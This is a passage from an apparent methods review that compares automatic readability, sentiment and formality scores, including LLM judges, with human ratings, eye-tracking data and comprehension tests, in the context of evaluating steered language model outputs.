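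A direct test would compare the scores with people's ratings of the same versions. Trott and Rivière collected ratings of this kind after asking GPT-4 Turbo to make 100 passages easier and harder to read at about the same length. Fifty-nine participants rated the readability of the results from 1 to 5, and none saw two versions of the same passage. The average was 4.48 for the easier versions, 3.97 for the originals and 2.50 for the harder ones. The experiment tested the model's rewriting rather than a readability score, but an evaluator could score all three versions and check whether the differences in score match the differences in ratings. The smaller gap between the originals and the easier versions would need careful interpretation, since the originals already averaged nearly 4 out of 5 and left little room for higher ratings.

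### Newer and more specialised tests of LLM judges

Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested five open models as judges, all fairly small by current standards. In the two whose built-in reasoning could be switched on and off, switching it on raised rho by an average of 0.14 over four datasets. Asking other models to write out an analysis first made almost no difference. The best configuration, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning and one example per level, had a higher rho than every formula on WeeBit, a collection of English texts for readers aged 7 to 16 (0.72 against 0.65), and on Slovene textbooks (0.75 against 0.44). Its rho was lower than that of average sentence length on the two collections of rewritten articles, which are the texts most like those in a steering experiment. Larger models may do better.

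An LLM judge also needs to rate readability separately from other attributes. *DETECT* (2025), a study of German text simplification, had people and LLM judges rate simplicity, fluency and preservation of meaning. The judges' ratings matched the human ones fairly well for meaning (r = 0.77) but poorly for simplicity (r = 0.28). The correlation between simplicity and meaning scores was only 0.25 for people but 0.82 for the judges. The judges' simplicity and fluency scores correlated at 0.94. An evaluator who used the judges' three ratings as separate axes would be measuring something close to a single general impression.

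LLM judges may also rate something other than what the prompt asks for. *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German paraphrases at several reading levels, used an LLM judge to assess whether each text's complexity suited its intended level, but the judge tended to rate the text's overall complexity. This would not matter if the ratings were used to measure difficulty, but it would if they were used to judge whether a model had written at the level a user requested.

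It would be more serious if LLM judges preferred polished prose. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applies the three prompts of Cachola and colleagues to abstracts from a leading machine learning conference between 1987 and 2024. Classical formulas show a steady decline in readability. Ratings from six LLM judges stayed roughly flat until 2022, then rose sharply when AI writing assistants became available. The paper attributes the rise to the surface fluency of AI-assisted prose. There are no human ratings of the same abstracts, so the rise could also be a real improvement that the formulas miss. If the paper is right, the bias would distort steering studies in a consistent direction, because the source is often human writing and the output always comes from a model.

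The rating scale also causes problems, because a 100-point scale can be almost as coarse in practice as a five-point one. When Belem and colleagues asked a judge to score school science explanations from 1 to 100, 81% of the texts received one of three values.

### The case for the formulas

Grossman and Chen found 337 papers from 2025 that applied readability formulas and only five that prompted LLMs to assess readability. Habit probably accounts for some of this, but formulas also take almost no compute, and the same program always gives the same text the same score. Thieffry and Martinc ran their best LLM judge twice on the same 567 texts with random sampling turned off, though on different hardware and with different context lengths. With one example per level in the prompt, 23% of its answers changed between runs and rho changed by 0.12. An evaluator who scored a source text in one run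 and its rewrite in another could mistake such a shift for an effect of steering.

Anyone can find out why a formula gives a wrong score. The wind turbine summary gets a high grade because of its long sentences and words such as "electricity", and an evaluator can check this by recomputing the grade without them. A judge's written explanation may not give the real reason for the score. Formulas are also adequate for distinguishing texts that differ widely in difficulty, as the results for children's encyclopedia articles show. If a model turns a research abstract into a story for eight-year-olds, the Flesch-Kincaid grade will very probably fall. It is much less dependable for a change of a grade or two, which is what "slightly" means on the difficulty axis of Chang and colleagues.

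Formulas and judges also seem to make different mistakes, since combining them works better than using either alone. Grossman and Chen convert both scores to standard deviations from the dataset's average and compute

combined score = *c* × judge's score + (1 − *c*) × formula's score

where *c* is the judge's stated confidence in its rating, scaled to run from 0.1 to 0.9. This raised the average result over the 14 datasets to 0.74 and beat the formulas on every one.

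The method was designed to rank texts, and using it as an axis creates a problem because *c* can differ between a source and its rewrite. If the judge's score is 1 and the formula's score is 0 for both versions, but the judge's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the combined score also rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though neither individual score changed. Equal, fixed weights avoid this, and in Grossman and Chen's tests they lowered the average result by only 0.012.

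## Sentiment and formality scores compared with human ratings

Most comparisons of sentiment and formality scores with human ratings come from style transfer. A model rewrites a sentence to make it positive or formal, people rate the result, and researchers correlate the ratings with an automatic score. This resembles a steering experiment more closely than ranking unrelated texts by difficulty does. However, the raters usually judge whether a rewrite succeeded, which is not quite the same as judging how much the sentiment or formality changed.

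### Sentiment transfer and detoxification

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with human ratings on two tasks. In sentiment transfer, a model turns a positive sentence into a negative one or the reverse. In detoxification, it removes insults and obscenities. The rewrites came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and smaller models trained for the tasks. The table shows Pearson's r between each scorer's scores and the human ratings of style.

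| Scorer | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, label only | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier, probability | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, rating scale | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating scale | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
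| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4's 0.92 is very high, but its yes-or-no answers reach 0.89, so nearly all of the agreement in English comes from separating rewrites that changed the sentiment from those that didn't. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can detect a reversal, but much weaker evidence that its ratings measure the size of a smaller change. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the classifier because its prompt included the source sentence, while the classifier scored only the rewrite.

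Llama 3.1 8B did far better with yes-or-no answers than with a rating scale, so the scale seems to have contributed to its poor results. Chang and colleagues checked their axes by having the same model compare two texts. Comparing two texts may suit the model better than rating one, but its results here are a reason not to treat it as a substitute for human raters.

The classifier's probability matched graded human ratings only slightly better than its "positive" or "negative" label did. If the probability measured how positive a rewrite was, the improvement should have been noticeable. The small gain fits the view that the probability mainly reflects the classifier's confidence in the label.

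In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024), evaluators scored 50 rewrites from each system, from 1 for no change of sentiment to 5 for a complete change. The English systems averaged between 4.22 and 4.90, so most rewrites scored near the top and a few failures had a large influence on the correlations. The classifier had labelled 93.4% of the English test sentences correctly, but accuracy on clearly positive and negative sentences is weak evidence of agreement with human ratings of individual rewrites.

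Classifier scores agree much better with human ratings when both are averaged over many outputs. Across six English systems in the 2024 figures, the average human rating and the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted correlate at 0.91. Comparing models over hundreds of outputs partly cancels errors on single sentences, but not errors that affect one model more than another.

Detoxification was harder for almost every scorer. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual toxicity score depends too much on the classifier because it ignores how toxic the source was. They tested an alternative in nine languages, using data in which people had judged whether the source or the rewrite was more toxic. Their score is 0 if the classifier rates the rewrite as more toxic than the source, and 1 if it rates the rewrite as at least as neutral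 as a human-written one. The new score matched the human judgments better than the usual one in every language except English.

This supports scoring a text before and after a rewrite, although the raters were asked for a comparison, which favours a relative score. Protasov and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on human judgements of 14 detoxification systems and tested it on six others. The trained model's toxicity scores had the highest correlation with human ratings in five of the nine languages. The training and test rewrites used the same source sentences, so the model could perform worse on new sentences. Still, Llama 3.1 8B's weak results in the table above probably do not reflect a fixed limit on what a model of its size can measure.

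### Word lists, newer models and rating scales

Before researchers began prompting language models for ratings, they mainly chose between word lists and trained classifiers. In 2021 Wouter van Atteveldt, Mariken van der Velden and Mark Boukes compared both with human coders on Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, followed by machine learning. None of the word lists came close to acceptable validity.

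In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) examined how stable language models' ratings are. They had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rate the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews written by people. They used 16 rating scales, which differed in whether they allowed decimals, how many points they had (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether they were centred on 0. They then rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and divided that range into negative, neutral and positive thirds.

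Changing one feature of the scale moved 8 to 10% of the reviews into a different third, and for toxicity it moved 29 to 40%. Adding detailed scoring criteria to the prompt made almost no difference. Some of the movement is unavoidable because a three-point scale forces a model to round, and some may be variation between runs, because the models generated their answers with random sampling.

The result bears on whether equal differences in score mean equal changes. Scales from −5 to +5 and from 0 to 10 have the same number of points, so if a model used both in the same linear way, rescaling would make the ratings identical. Where the rescaled ratings differ, the distance between two texts depends partly on the numbers in the prompt. Using one scale throughout a study avoids inconsistency but does not show that its intervals are correct. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with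 at least one other scale.

Small studies of sentiment labels can also overstate agreement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a language model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 text fragments. They agreed with the model about as often as with each other, between 70 and 80% of the time. But they were correcting labels they could already see, and people tend to leave plausible labels unchanged.

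### Formality classifiers and regressors

The best-known tests of formality scorers predate the use of language models as judges. Rao and Tetreault reported in 2018 that their formality model's scores had rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 with human ratings of rewrites in the study's two subject areas.

*Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 papers on formality transfer. Most used a classifier to count how many of a system's rewrites were formal. In 59% of cases, the system with the highest count was not the one people ranked best. Only 11 of the papers reported both classifier and human results for style, so the percentage is imprecise, but it is still a poor record for a measure meant to compare systems.

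How well formality scores match human ratings depends partly on the texts. The English classifier that Briakou and colleagues tested scored 90 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for separating informal forum sentences from formal rewrites by people. But rewrites by the systems of the time clustered around neutral formality, where the classifier did worst. In Portuguese, French and Italian, it also labelled too many sentences formal.

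Regressors did better than classifiers. The best regressor had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.67 in English, 0.72 in Portuguese, 0.59 in French and 0.61 in Italian, although it was trained only on English ratings. Briakou and colleagues recommended that researchers measure formality with regressors instead of classifiers.

A year later, Lai and colleagues got a different result with three scorers of their own. They collected 640 rewrites from eight systems, half made more formal and half less formal. Two people rated each rewrite from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted the target style. The classifier trained on GYAFC, the corpus of forum sentences and formal rewrites, had a tau of 0.42 with the ratings, which means the two put 71% of pairs in the same order. The regressor's tau was 0.33, or about 67% of pairs. When scores and ratings were averaged for each system, Pearson's r was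 0.97 for the classifier and 0.93 for the regressor.

The raters did different tasks, which may explain much of the conflict. In the ratings used by Briakou and colleagues, people placed each rewrite on a scale from very informal to very formal, and a regressor learns to predict a position on such a scale. Lai and colleagues asked whether a rewrite fitted its target, which is closer to a classifier's yes-or-no output. Their test sentences also came from GYAFC, so the classifier was scoring text similar to its training data. The first task is more relevant to an axis, because a user may ask for text that is only slightly more formal.

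Lai and colleagues also found that agreement fell when they compared only the best systems, especially for the regressor. Current models would all count as good systems by 2022 standards, so the high correlations across those eight systems may overstate how well the scores agree with human ratings when comparing models today.

LLM judges have not clearly beaten the older scorers on formality. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) found that Llama 3 70B's scores correlated with the ratings from Lai and colleagues at a Pearson's r of 0.57, while the GYAFC classifier had reached 0.67. On a set of sentiment rewrites, Llama's correlation was 0.46.

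Pauli and colleagues also tried comparing the probability of each word in the rewrite under two kinds of instruction, rather than asking for a rating. One kind asks for a change of style, and the other asks for a paraphrase or repetition of the source. Words more probable under the first count as evidence of a style change. The method reached 0.57 on the sentiment rewrites, better than the judge, but only 0.19 on formality. A scorer validated on one attribute may therefore fail on another.

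*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) provides the closest test to a steering evaluation. It steers a model towards informal language by altering its activations. GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs from 0 to 1, and people independently rated 30 outputs in each of four languages. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77 in English, 0.80 in German, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With only 30 texts per language, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.56 to 0.88 for English and 0.01 to 0.64 for Russian.

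In each language, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was within 0.10 of the human average. Matching averages don't rule out bias, although *A Universal Vibe?* interprets this result as a sign that the remaining disagreement is noise and not bias. If people rate two texts 0.2 and 0.8 and the judge rates them 0.4 and 0.6, the averages are identical and the order is correct, but the gap between the judge's scores is only a third of the gap between the human ratings. An evaluator who used such scores to measure steering would greatly underestimate the change.

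### The Heylighen-Dewaele index

There is little direct evidence on how the Heylighen-Dewaele index compares with human ratings of formality. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) mentions an earlier study in which the formality scores of sentences "correlated well with human annotation", but gives no number. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (Lahiri, 2015) calls the index unreliable for texts as short as a sentence.

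Lahiri gives "For all the stars in the sky, I do not care" as an example of a sentence whose words are formal but whose overall effect is not. Six of its 11 words are nouns, prepositions or articles, and four are pronouns, verbs or adverbs. If "all" belongs to neither group, the formality index is 59, which is 0.65 on Chang and colleagues' formality axis, well into the formal half.

Such errors might average out over the mixture of sentences in a longer text. Lahiri cites work in which the index distinguished well between 17 genres, consistent with Heylighen and Dewaele's results. In another study he cites, it gave diary entries and the comments on them the same score. None of this shows whether the index tracks the change people notice when a model rewrites a page on the same topic. The tau of 0.47 that Chang and colleagues report is for rewrites, but the judgements came from Llama 3.1 8B,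 not people.

### Disagreement among raters

Human ratings are an imperfect standard because raters disagree. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.86 for content and 0.66 for fluency, but only 0.52 for style. Experts also disagree. In *Parallel Data Augmentation for Formality Style Transfer* (2020), two annotators with linguistics degrees rated how much more formal a sentence had become, and their ratings correlated at 0.62.

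As with the readability ratings, this disagreement puts a ceiling on any scorer's correlation with the ratings, equal to the square root of the ratings' reliability. The table gives this ceiling for three collections of formality ratings, again calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula. Lahiri had five people rate each of 7,032 sentences from 1 to 7, then repeated the exercise with more experienced crowd workers. His figures are rank correlations, so their ceilings are approximate.

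| Ratings | Correlation between the two sets | Ceiling for a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, two raters | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| *Parallel Data Augmentation for Formality Style Transfer*, two raters | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Lahiri, two rounds of five raters | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Lahiri, news sentences only | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The GYAFC classifier's agreement with human ratings is 0.67, out of a maximum of 0.83 given the random error in those ratings. Dividing 0.67 by 0.83 gives 0.81, an estimate of how well the classifier would match ratings without that error. The low agreement on news sentences is probably another case of range restriction, since news writing varies less in formality than a mixture of news, blogs and forums.

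The same reasoning also gives a minimum reliability for the English sentiment ratings. GPT-4's correlation with them was 0.92, so their reliability had to be at least 0.92², or 0.85, unless GPT-4 and the raters made the same mistakes. People apparently agree much more on whether a sentence has changed from positive to negative than on how formal it is. This makes correlations for the two attributes hard to compare. A formality scorer with an r of 0.7 may be about as close to its ceiling as a sentiment scorer with an r of 0.8.

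The ceiling assumes that raters share one idea of the attribute and apply it with random errors, which may not be true of formality ratings. One rater may pay most attention to slang and punctuation, and another to precise wording. Their average then mixes surface and deep formality, and adding more raters makes it more stable but does not make it a measure of either. A scorer that measured only deep formality, and did so perfectly, would still do badly against such ratings.

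The numbers on a scale also affect how people rate. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which the verbal labels at both ends stayed the same but the numbers ran either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. Respondents chose the lower half less often on the second scale, apparently because a negative number suggested the opposite of the attribute instead of its absence. Human ratings therefore don't necessarily have equal intervals either, and a scorer that matches them perfectly could reproduce the same distortion.

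### Ratings of style, content and fluency

Raters in style transfer studies usually score each rewrite for style, preservation of content and fluency. Pauli and colleagues examined five earlier datasets and found that these ratings often aren't independent of each other.

| Attribute changed | Style and content | Style and fluency | Fluency and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality (Lai and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
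| Sentiment | −0.34 | not available | not available |
| Simplicity, first dataset | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Simplicity, second dataset | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Appropriateness of arguments | 0.10 | 0.67 | −0.02 |

Pauli and colleagues suggest that the scores can correlate positively because a system that does well on one tends to do well on the others. They also suggest that a large change of style can damage the content, which produces negative correlations. Raters may also affect the correlations by letting a general impression of a sentence influence all three scores.

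The first two effects may both be present in the formality data. Style and content correlate at 0.39 overall, but the standard partial correlation formula gives about −0.20 when fluency is held constant. Among equally fluent rewrites, those that fitted the target style better tended to preserve slightly less of the content.

In the data from Lai and colleagues, average fluency ratings correlate with style ratings at 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 of the best formality classifier. A scorer that measured only fluency could therefore match the style ratings as well as the classifier does, so a correlation of that size can't show by itself that a scorer measures formality.

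An evaluator can check whether a formality scorer also measures fluency by correlating its scores with human fluency ratings as well as formality ratings, or by comparing rewrites that people found equally fluent. The second method discards much of the variation in the data and needs more ratings, but it is worth using if the evaluator intends to report formality and fluency as separate effects of steering.

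### How the choice of test texts changes the verdict

Pauli and colleagues showed how much the evaluation of a metric can depend on the test texts. They tested metrics of content preservation, not style, but the same problem can arise with a sentiment or formality scorer. They started with ordinary rewrites by models and people, then built a harder test of 500 rewrites.

The harder test gives two rewrites of each source sentence, one that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the original wording but introduces an error. One task is to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the first rewrite, the two presidents strengthen "important ties over lunch". In the second, the Chinese president enjoys lunches with "the Brazilian first lady".

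The next table shows correlations with human ratings of content preservation. BLEU counts word sequences that a rewrite shares with its source, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a neural network computes for the words in each text. The first two columns give averages over several datasets.

| Metric | Rewrites by models | Rewrites by people | Constructed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
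| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

BERTScore was the best of the three on rewrites by models and almost useless on the constructed test. Pauli and colleagues think that successful rewrites in the existing data happened to stay close to their sources, so a metric of similarity could appear to measure content. The constructed test removed that correlation to expose the weakness, so its figures don't estimate how BERTScore performs on typical outputs. They do show that BERTScore's good results depended on a regularity in the data, which might not hold for a model that rewrites differently.

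Formality data contain similar correlations. In GYAFC, formal sentences tend to have better punctuation, and in the ratings from Lai and colleagues, rewrites that fit the target style tend to be more fluent. A test set could separate these attributes by including clumsy sentences with formal vocabulary and fluent, well-punctuated sentences full of slang. Agreement with human ratings on those sentences would be much stronger evidence that a scorer measures formality than a high correlation on ordinary rewrites.

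## Readability scores compared with comprehension tests and eye movements

Ratings record people's opinions of how easy a text is to read, while comprehension tests and eye tracking record what happens when they read it. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A reader may find a page of short sentences easy but misunderstand it, or find a contract difficult but answer every question about it correctly. A user who asks for an easier text usually wants readers to understand more of it or read it with less effort, and only comprehension tests and eye tracking test this directly.

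Flesch and Kincaid both fitted their readability formulas to comprehension results, so comprehension tests ought to be a suitable check on the formulas. But a comprehension score depends on the questions as well as the text. Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage would be "far better", but that nobody had collected any.

### Eye tracking on two versions of the same text

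Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to supply such data in *Surprisal Takes It All*. They began with 360 native English speakers. The final version, which *Computational Linguistics* accepted in July 2026, covers 638 adults, including non-native speakers, and 3.7 million word tokens.

The participants read 162 paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. A website for English learners had published each article in its original form and in a version its editors had simplified by judgement, without a formula. Simplification shortened the average paragraph from 120 words to 97, and the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9. The shorter sentences alone lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 0.39 × 3.9 = 1.5, a change small enough to count as "slightly" on the difficulty axis of Chang and colleagues. Each participant read 54 paragraphs, half of them simplified, and saw only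 one version of each.

A reader's eyes stop on a word, which is called a fixation, and then jump to another. The main analysis uses three measures of these movements:

- Total fixation time is the time a reader's eyes spend on a word, including return visits, averaged over the words they did not skip.
- Skip rate is the share of words on which the eyes never stop.
- Regression rate is the number of backward jumps per word.

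Suppose someone reads a ten-word sentence, skips three words, spends 2,100 milliseconds on the other seven and jumps back once. The average fixation time is 300 milliseconds per fixated word, and across all ten words the skip rate is 0.3 and the regression rate is 0.1. Easier texts should produce shorter fixation times, more skipping and fewer regressions.

For each text, Gruteke Klein and colleagues average each measure over the readers of each version, then compute two differences:

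change in reading ease = measure for the original − measure for the simplified version

change in score = score of the original − score of the simplified version

A scorer's result is Pearson's r between these two differences across all the texts. Evaluating a steered model involves the same problem, with the source as the original and the model's output as the simplified version.

### How well the scores predicted the change

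Alongside the readability scores, the study tested simple properties of words that psychologists use to predict reading times. One of these is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word given the preceding words)

A language model estimates each word's probability from the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After "salt and", "pepper" has a low surprisal and "plutonium" has a high one. A text's score is the average surprisal of its words. The original articles scored 5.01 bits and the simplified ones 4.77.

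The table gives the size of the correlations with reading speed (in words per second) and with fixations per word. The figures come from *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 611 readers. TextEvaluator is a commercial system from the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher.

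| Scorer | Speed, sentences | Speed, paragraphs | Fixations, sentences | Fixations, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Lexile | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| TextEvaluator | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
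| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Word frequency | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Word length | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Surprisal | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The change in a paragraph's Flesch-Kincaid grade has a correlation of 0.21 with the change in its reading speed, so using the grade to predict reading speed reduces the typical error by about 2%. Surprisal reduces it by about 8%, which is still small. For the 790 pairs of sentences, rough 95% intervals for the correlation with reading speed are 0.07 to 0.21 for the grade and 0.31 to 0.43 for surprisal, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals overlap for paragraphs, where there are only 162 pairs.

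Some of the weakness comes from noise in the eye-tracking data. Simplification shortened total fixation time by only 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers, and people's eye movements vary a great deal. But the noise is the same for every scorer, so it does not explain why average word length did better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

Reliance on sentence length may explain why some formulas did worse than others. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the two best formulas, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, were also the most closely related to word length. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which gives sentence length more weight than Reading Ease does, did worse than Reading Ease in all four columns of the table. Lexile measures also depend partly on sentence length, and they reached only 0.04 for reading speed on sentences, against 0.34 for word frequency alone.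 MetaMetrics designed the Lexile scale mainly for schoolchildren, not adults, but an evaluator who applies it to ordinary prose should not expect a 200-Lexile drop to increase reading speed twice as much as a 100-Lexile drop.

The six LLM judges' ratings correlated with reading speed at 0.17 to 0.25 for sentences and 0.09 to 0.28 for paragraphs. The results varied little across four prompts, each of which asked for a rating of a single text. A prompt that shows the judge both versions might work better, and so might models newer than the 2024 and 2025 ones tested.

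The scores could have these low correlations and still get the direction of change right. For example, if the grades of three paragraphs fall by 1, 2 and 3, and their readers speed up by 20, 10 and 20 words per minute, the score gets the direction right every time but the correlation is 0. On average, the simplified articles had better scores and people read them faster. The study is therefore weak evidence against the claim that formulas order two versions correctly. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that equal differences in score mean equal changes for the reader, which is the claim miscalibration depends on.

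The choice of measures may also favour word-based scores. Reading speed, skip rate and fixation time are averages per word, and people spend longer on long words and skip them less. If an editor replaces "necessitated" with "made it necessary to have", time per word will probably fall, even if the whole sentence takes just as long to read. Comparing the total time readers need for the same information would avoid this problem, but the simplified paragraphs here also contained somewhat less information.

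### What happens when the topic stays the same

Gruteke Klein and colleagues also correlated the scores with eye movements in the usual way, across all the texts, without pairing the two versions. Most scores correlated more strongly this way. For total fixation time on paragraphs, pairing lowered the correlation by 0.11 for Reading Ease, 0.13 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, 0.23 for Dale-Chall and 0.24 for Lexile, but by only 0.04 for surprisal.

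Their explanation is that the formulas partly measure topic. An article about central banking has longer and rarer words than one about a lost dog, and people may read it more slowly because they know less about the subject. A formula that counts long words would then predict the slower reading even though the subject caused it. When both versions are about central banking, they differ only in the writing, so the formula can't benefit from a difference in topic.

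Range restriction could also lower the correlations, since two versions of a paragraph differ less than two unrelated paragraphs do. But that should have affected surprisal too, so topic probably accounts for at least part of the drop. The correlations for word length and word frequency also fell on paragraphs, by 0.13 and 0.17, about as much as those for several of the formulas, although Gruteke Klein and colleagues describe both measures as stable.

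Either way, a correlation across unrelated texts overstates how well a formula will measure a rewrite on the same topic.

### Surprisal as a possible axis

Surprisal takes little compute to calculate and needs no human ratings. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards, for their main analysis, and the results barely changed when they tried 31 other models with up to 13 billion parameters.

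Surprisal is less good at predicting people's opinions of how easy a text is. On the CLEAR excerpts, its correlation with human judgements of ease was −0.43 (negative because surprising texts are harder), while Trott and Rivière reported 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. In the eye-tracking study, surprisal did better than the LLM judges. The two studies used different judges and texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a judge can predict what people say about a text without being good at predicting how much faster they will read a new version.

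*Where Patients Slow Down*, an eye-tracking study of French clinical and general texts, found correlations of up to about 0.26 between surprisal and early reading measures. The correlations were highest for surprisal from the smallest models, so the choice of model may matter more outside English news. The study used only seven texts, each in an original and a simplified version.

Text meant to be simpler does not always have lower surprisal. In a collection of matched sentences from English Wikipedia and its Simple English edition, average surprisal was slightly higher for the simple sentences (5.98 bits against 5.91). Earlier research had found that about half of these pairs were mismatched or not really simplified, so the result may come from flaws in the collection.

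Using surprisal to evaluate steered models could cause a more serious problem, because language models tend to write words to which language models assign high probability. A model's rewrite might therefore have lower surprisal than its human source even if the user asked for a harder text. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested only simplifications written by people, and they note that their results may not extend to automated ones. Their participants also included no children, older readers or people with reading impairments, although much of the demand for readability scores concerns these groups.

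### Rewriting texts to lower their grade

Reading ease is only one part of readability, because people can read a text quickly and learn little from it. In several older experiments, researchers rewrote passages to improve their readability scores, then tested whether people understood them better.

Military contracts increasingly required manuals to meet a readability score, and the US Navy wanted to know whether this made them easier to understand. Duffy and U'Ren (1982) tested this for the Navy in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and wrote three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced unfamiliar words with words from lists of common ones. In the second, they turned every sentence into a simple sentence with at most two phrases. In the third, they made both changes.

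| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Navy recruits then read the passages in four experiments. Each recruit received only one kind of version.

| Recruits | Task | Largest benefit of simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Answer questions they had seen before reading | Simpler words raised correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3% |
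| 571 | Answer questions with the passage in view, under time pressure | Simpler words raised weaker readers' correct answers from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| 124 | Restore every fifth word, with no time limit | 1.5 percentage points, not significant |
| 244 | Answer questions they saw only after reading | Simpler words raised weaker readers' scores by 13% |

Simplifying the sentences lowered the grade by about four and had no significant effect on comprehension in any experiment. Simplifying the words lowered the grade by only 1.4, but in the last experiment it produced the one effect that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter. That effect may be inflated, because they had also put simpler words into the questions. The grade therefore did not predict how much a revision would help or which revision would help more. Both this study and the eye-tracking study suggest that the Flesch-Kincaid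 grade gives sentence length too much weight.

The word-restoring experiment used the same kind of readers and nearly the same procedure as Kincaid and colleagues had used to derive the formula, so the grade should have been more likely to predict comprehension there. But it was also the smallest experiment, with 31 recruits per version, and could have missed a modest benefit. In two of the experiments, random assignment produced groups with unequal reading skills, so the researchers had to leave out the strongest readers in one and adjust the results statistically in the other. These limitations are unlikely to have hidden an improvement as large as a drop of six grades would imply.

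Other experiments had similar results. Duffy and U'Ren describe a 1962 study in which Edmund Coleman rewrote part of a psychology textbook with sentences averaging either 38.6 or 15.4 words. That difference changes the Flesch-Kincaid score by nine grades, but comprehension differed only marginally. In 1974 Siegel, Lautman and Burkett simplified technical materials by 3.5 grades and found a marginal benefit in one of three experiments.

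George Klare, a leading readability researcher, explained such failures in 1976 by arguing that simplification may not help readers who are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. He also argued that it should work best when a writer simplifies both words and sentences. This is a reasonable defence, since strong readers can cope with difficult text. Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments to meet the conditions in which he expected simplification to help, with unfamiliar topics, little motivation, a wide range of reading skill and, in one case, severe time pressure. In the multiple-choice experiments, the version with simpler words and sentences still did no better than the version with simpler words alone.

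Simplification sometimes improves comprehension, particularly for people reading in a second language. Nomoto (2023), in *The Fewer Splits are Better*, cites work by Scott Crossley and colleagues in which these readers read simplified texts faster and answered questions about them better. He also cites a 1991 experiment in which Steven Ross and colleagues added explanations to a text instead of simplifying it. Students scored higher on this version than on the original, even though it was longer.

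### Why a good predictor can fail after an edit

Duffy and U'Ren also correlated each original passage's Flesch-Kincaid grade with the number of questions recruits answered correctly about it. The correlation was −0.70 in one experiment and −0.57 in another, so passages with higher grades tended to be harder. It was −0.77 and −0.84 for the passages with both kinds of simplification, but close to 0 in both experiments for the versions with simpler words alone. These figures are very imprecise because there were only eight passages, but they suggest that the formula can predict which of two existing passages is harder and still fail to predict what happens when someone rewrites one of them.

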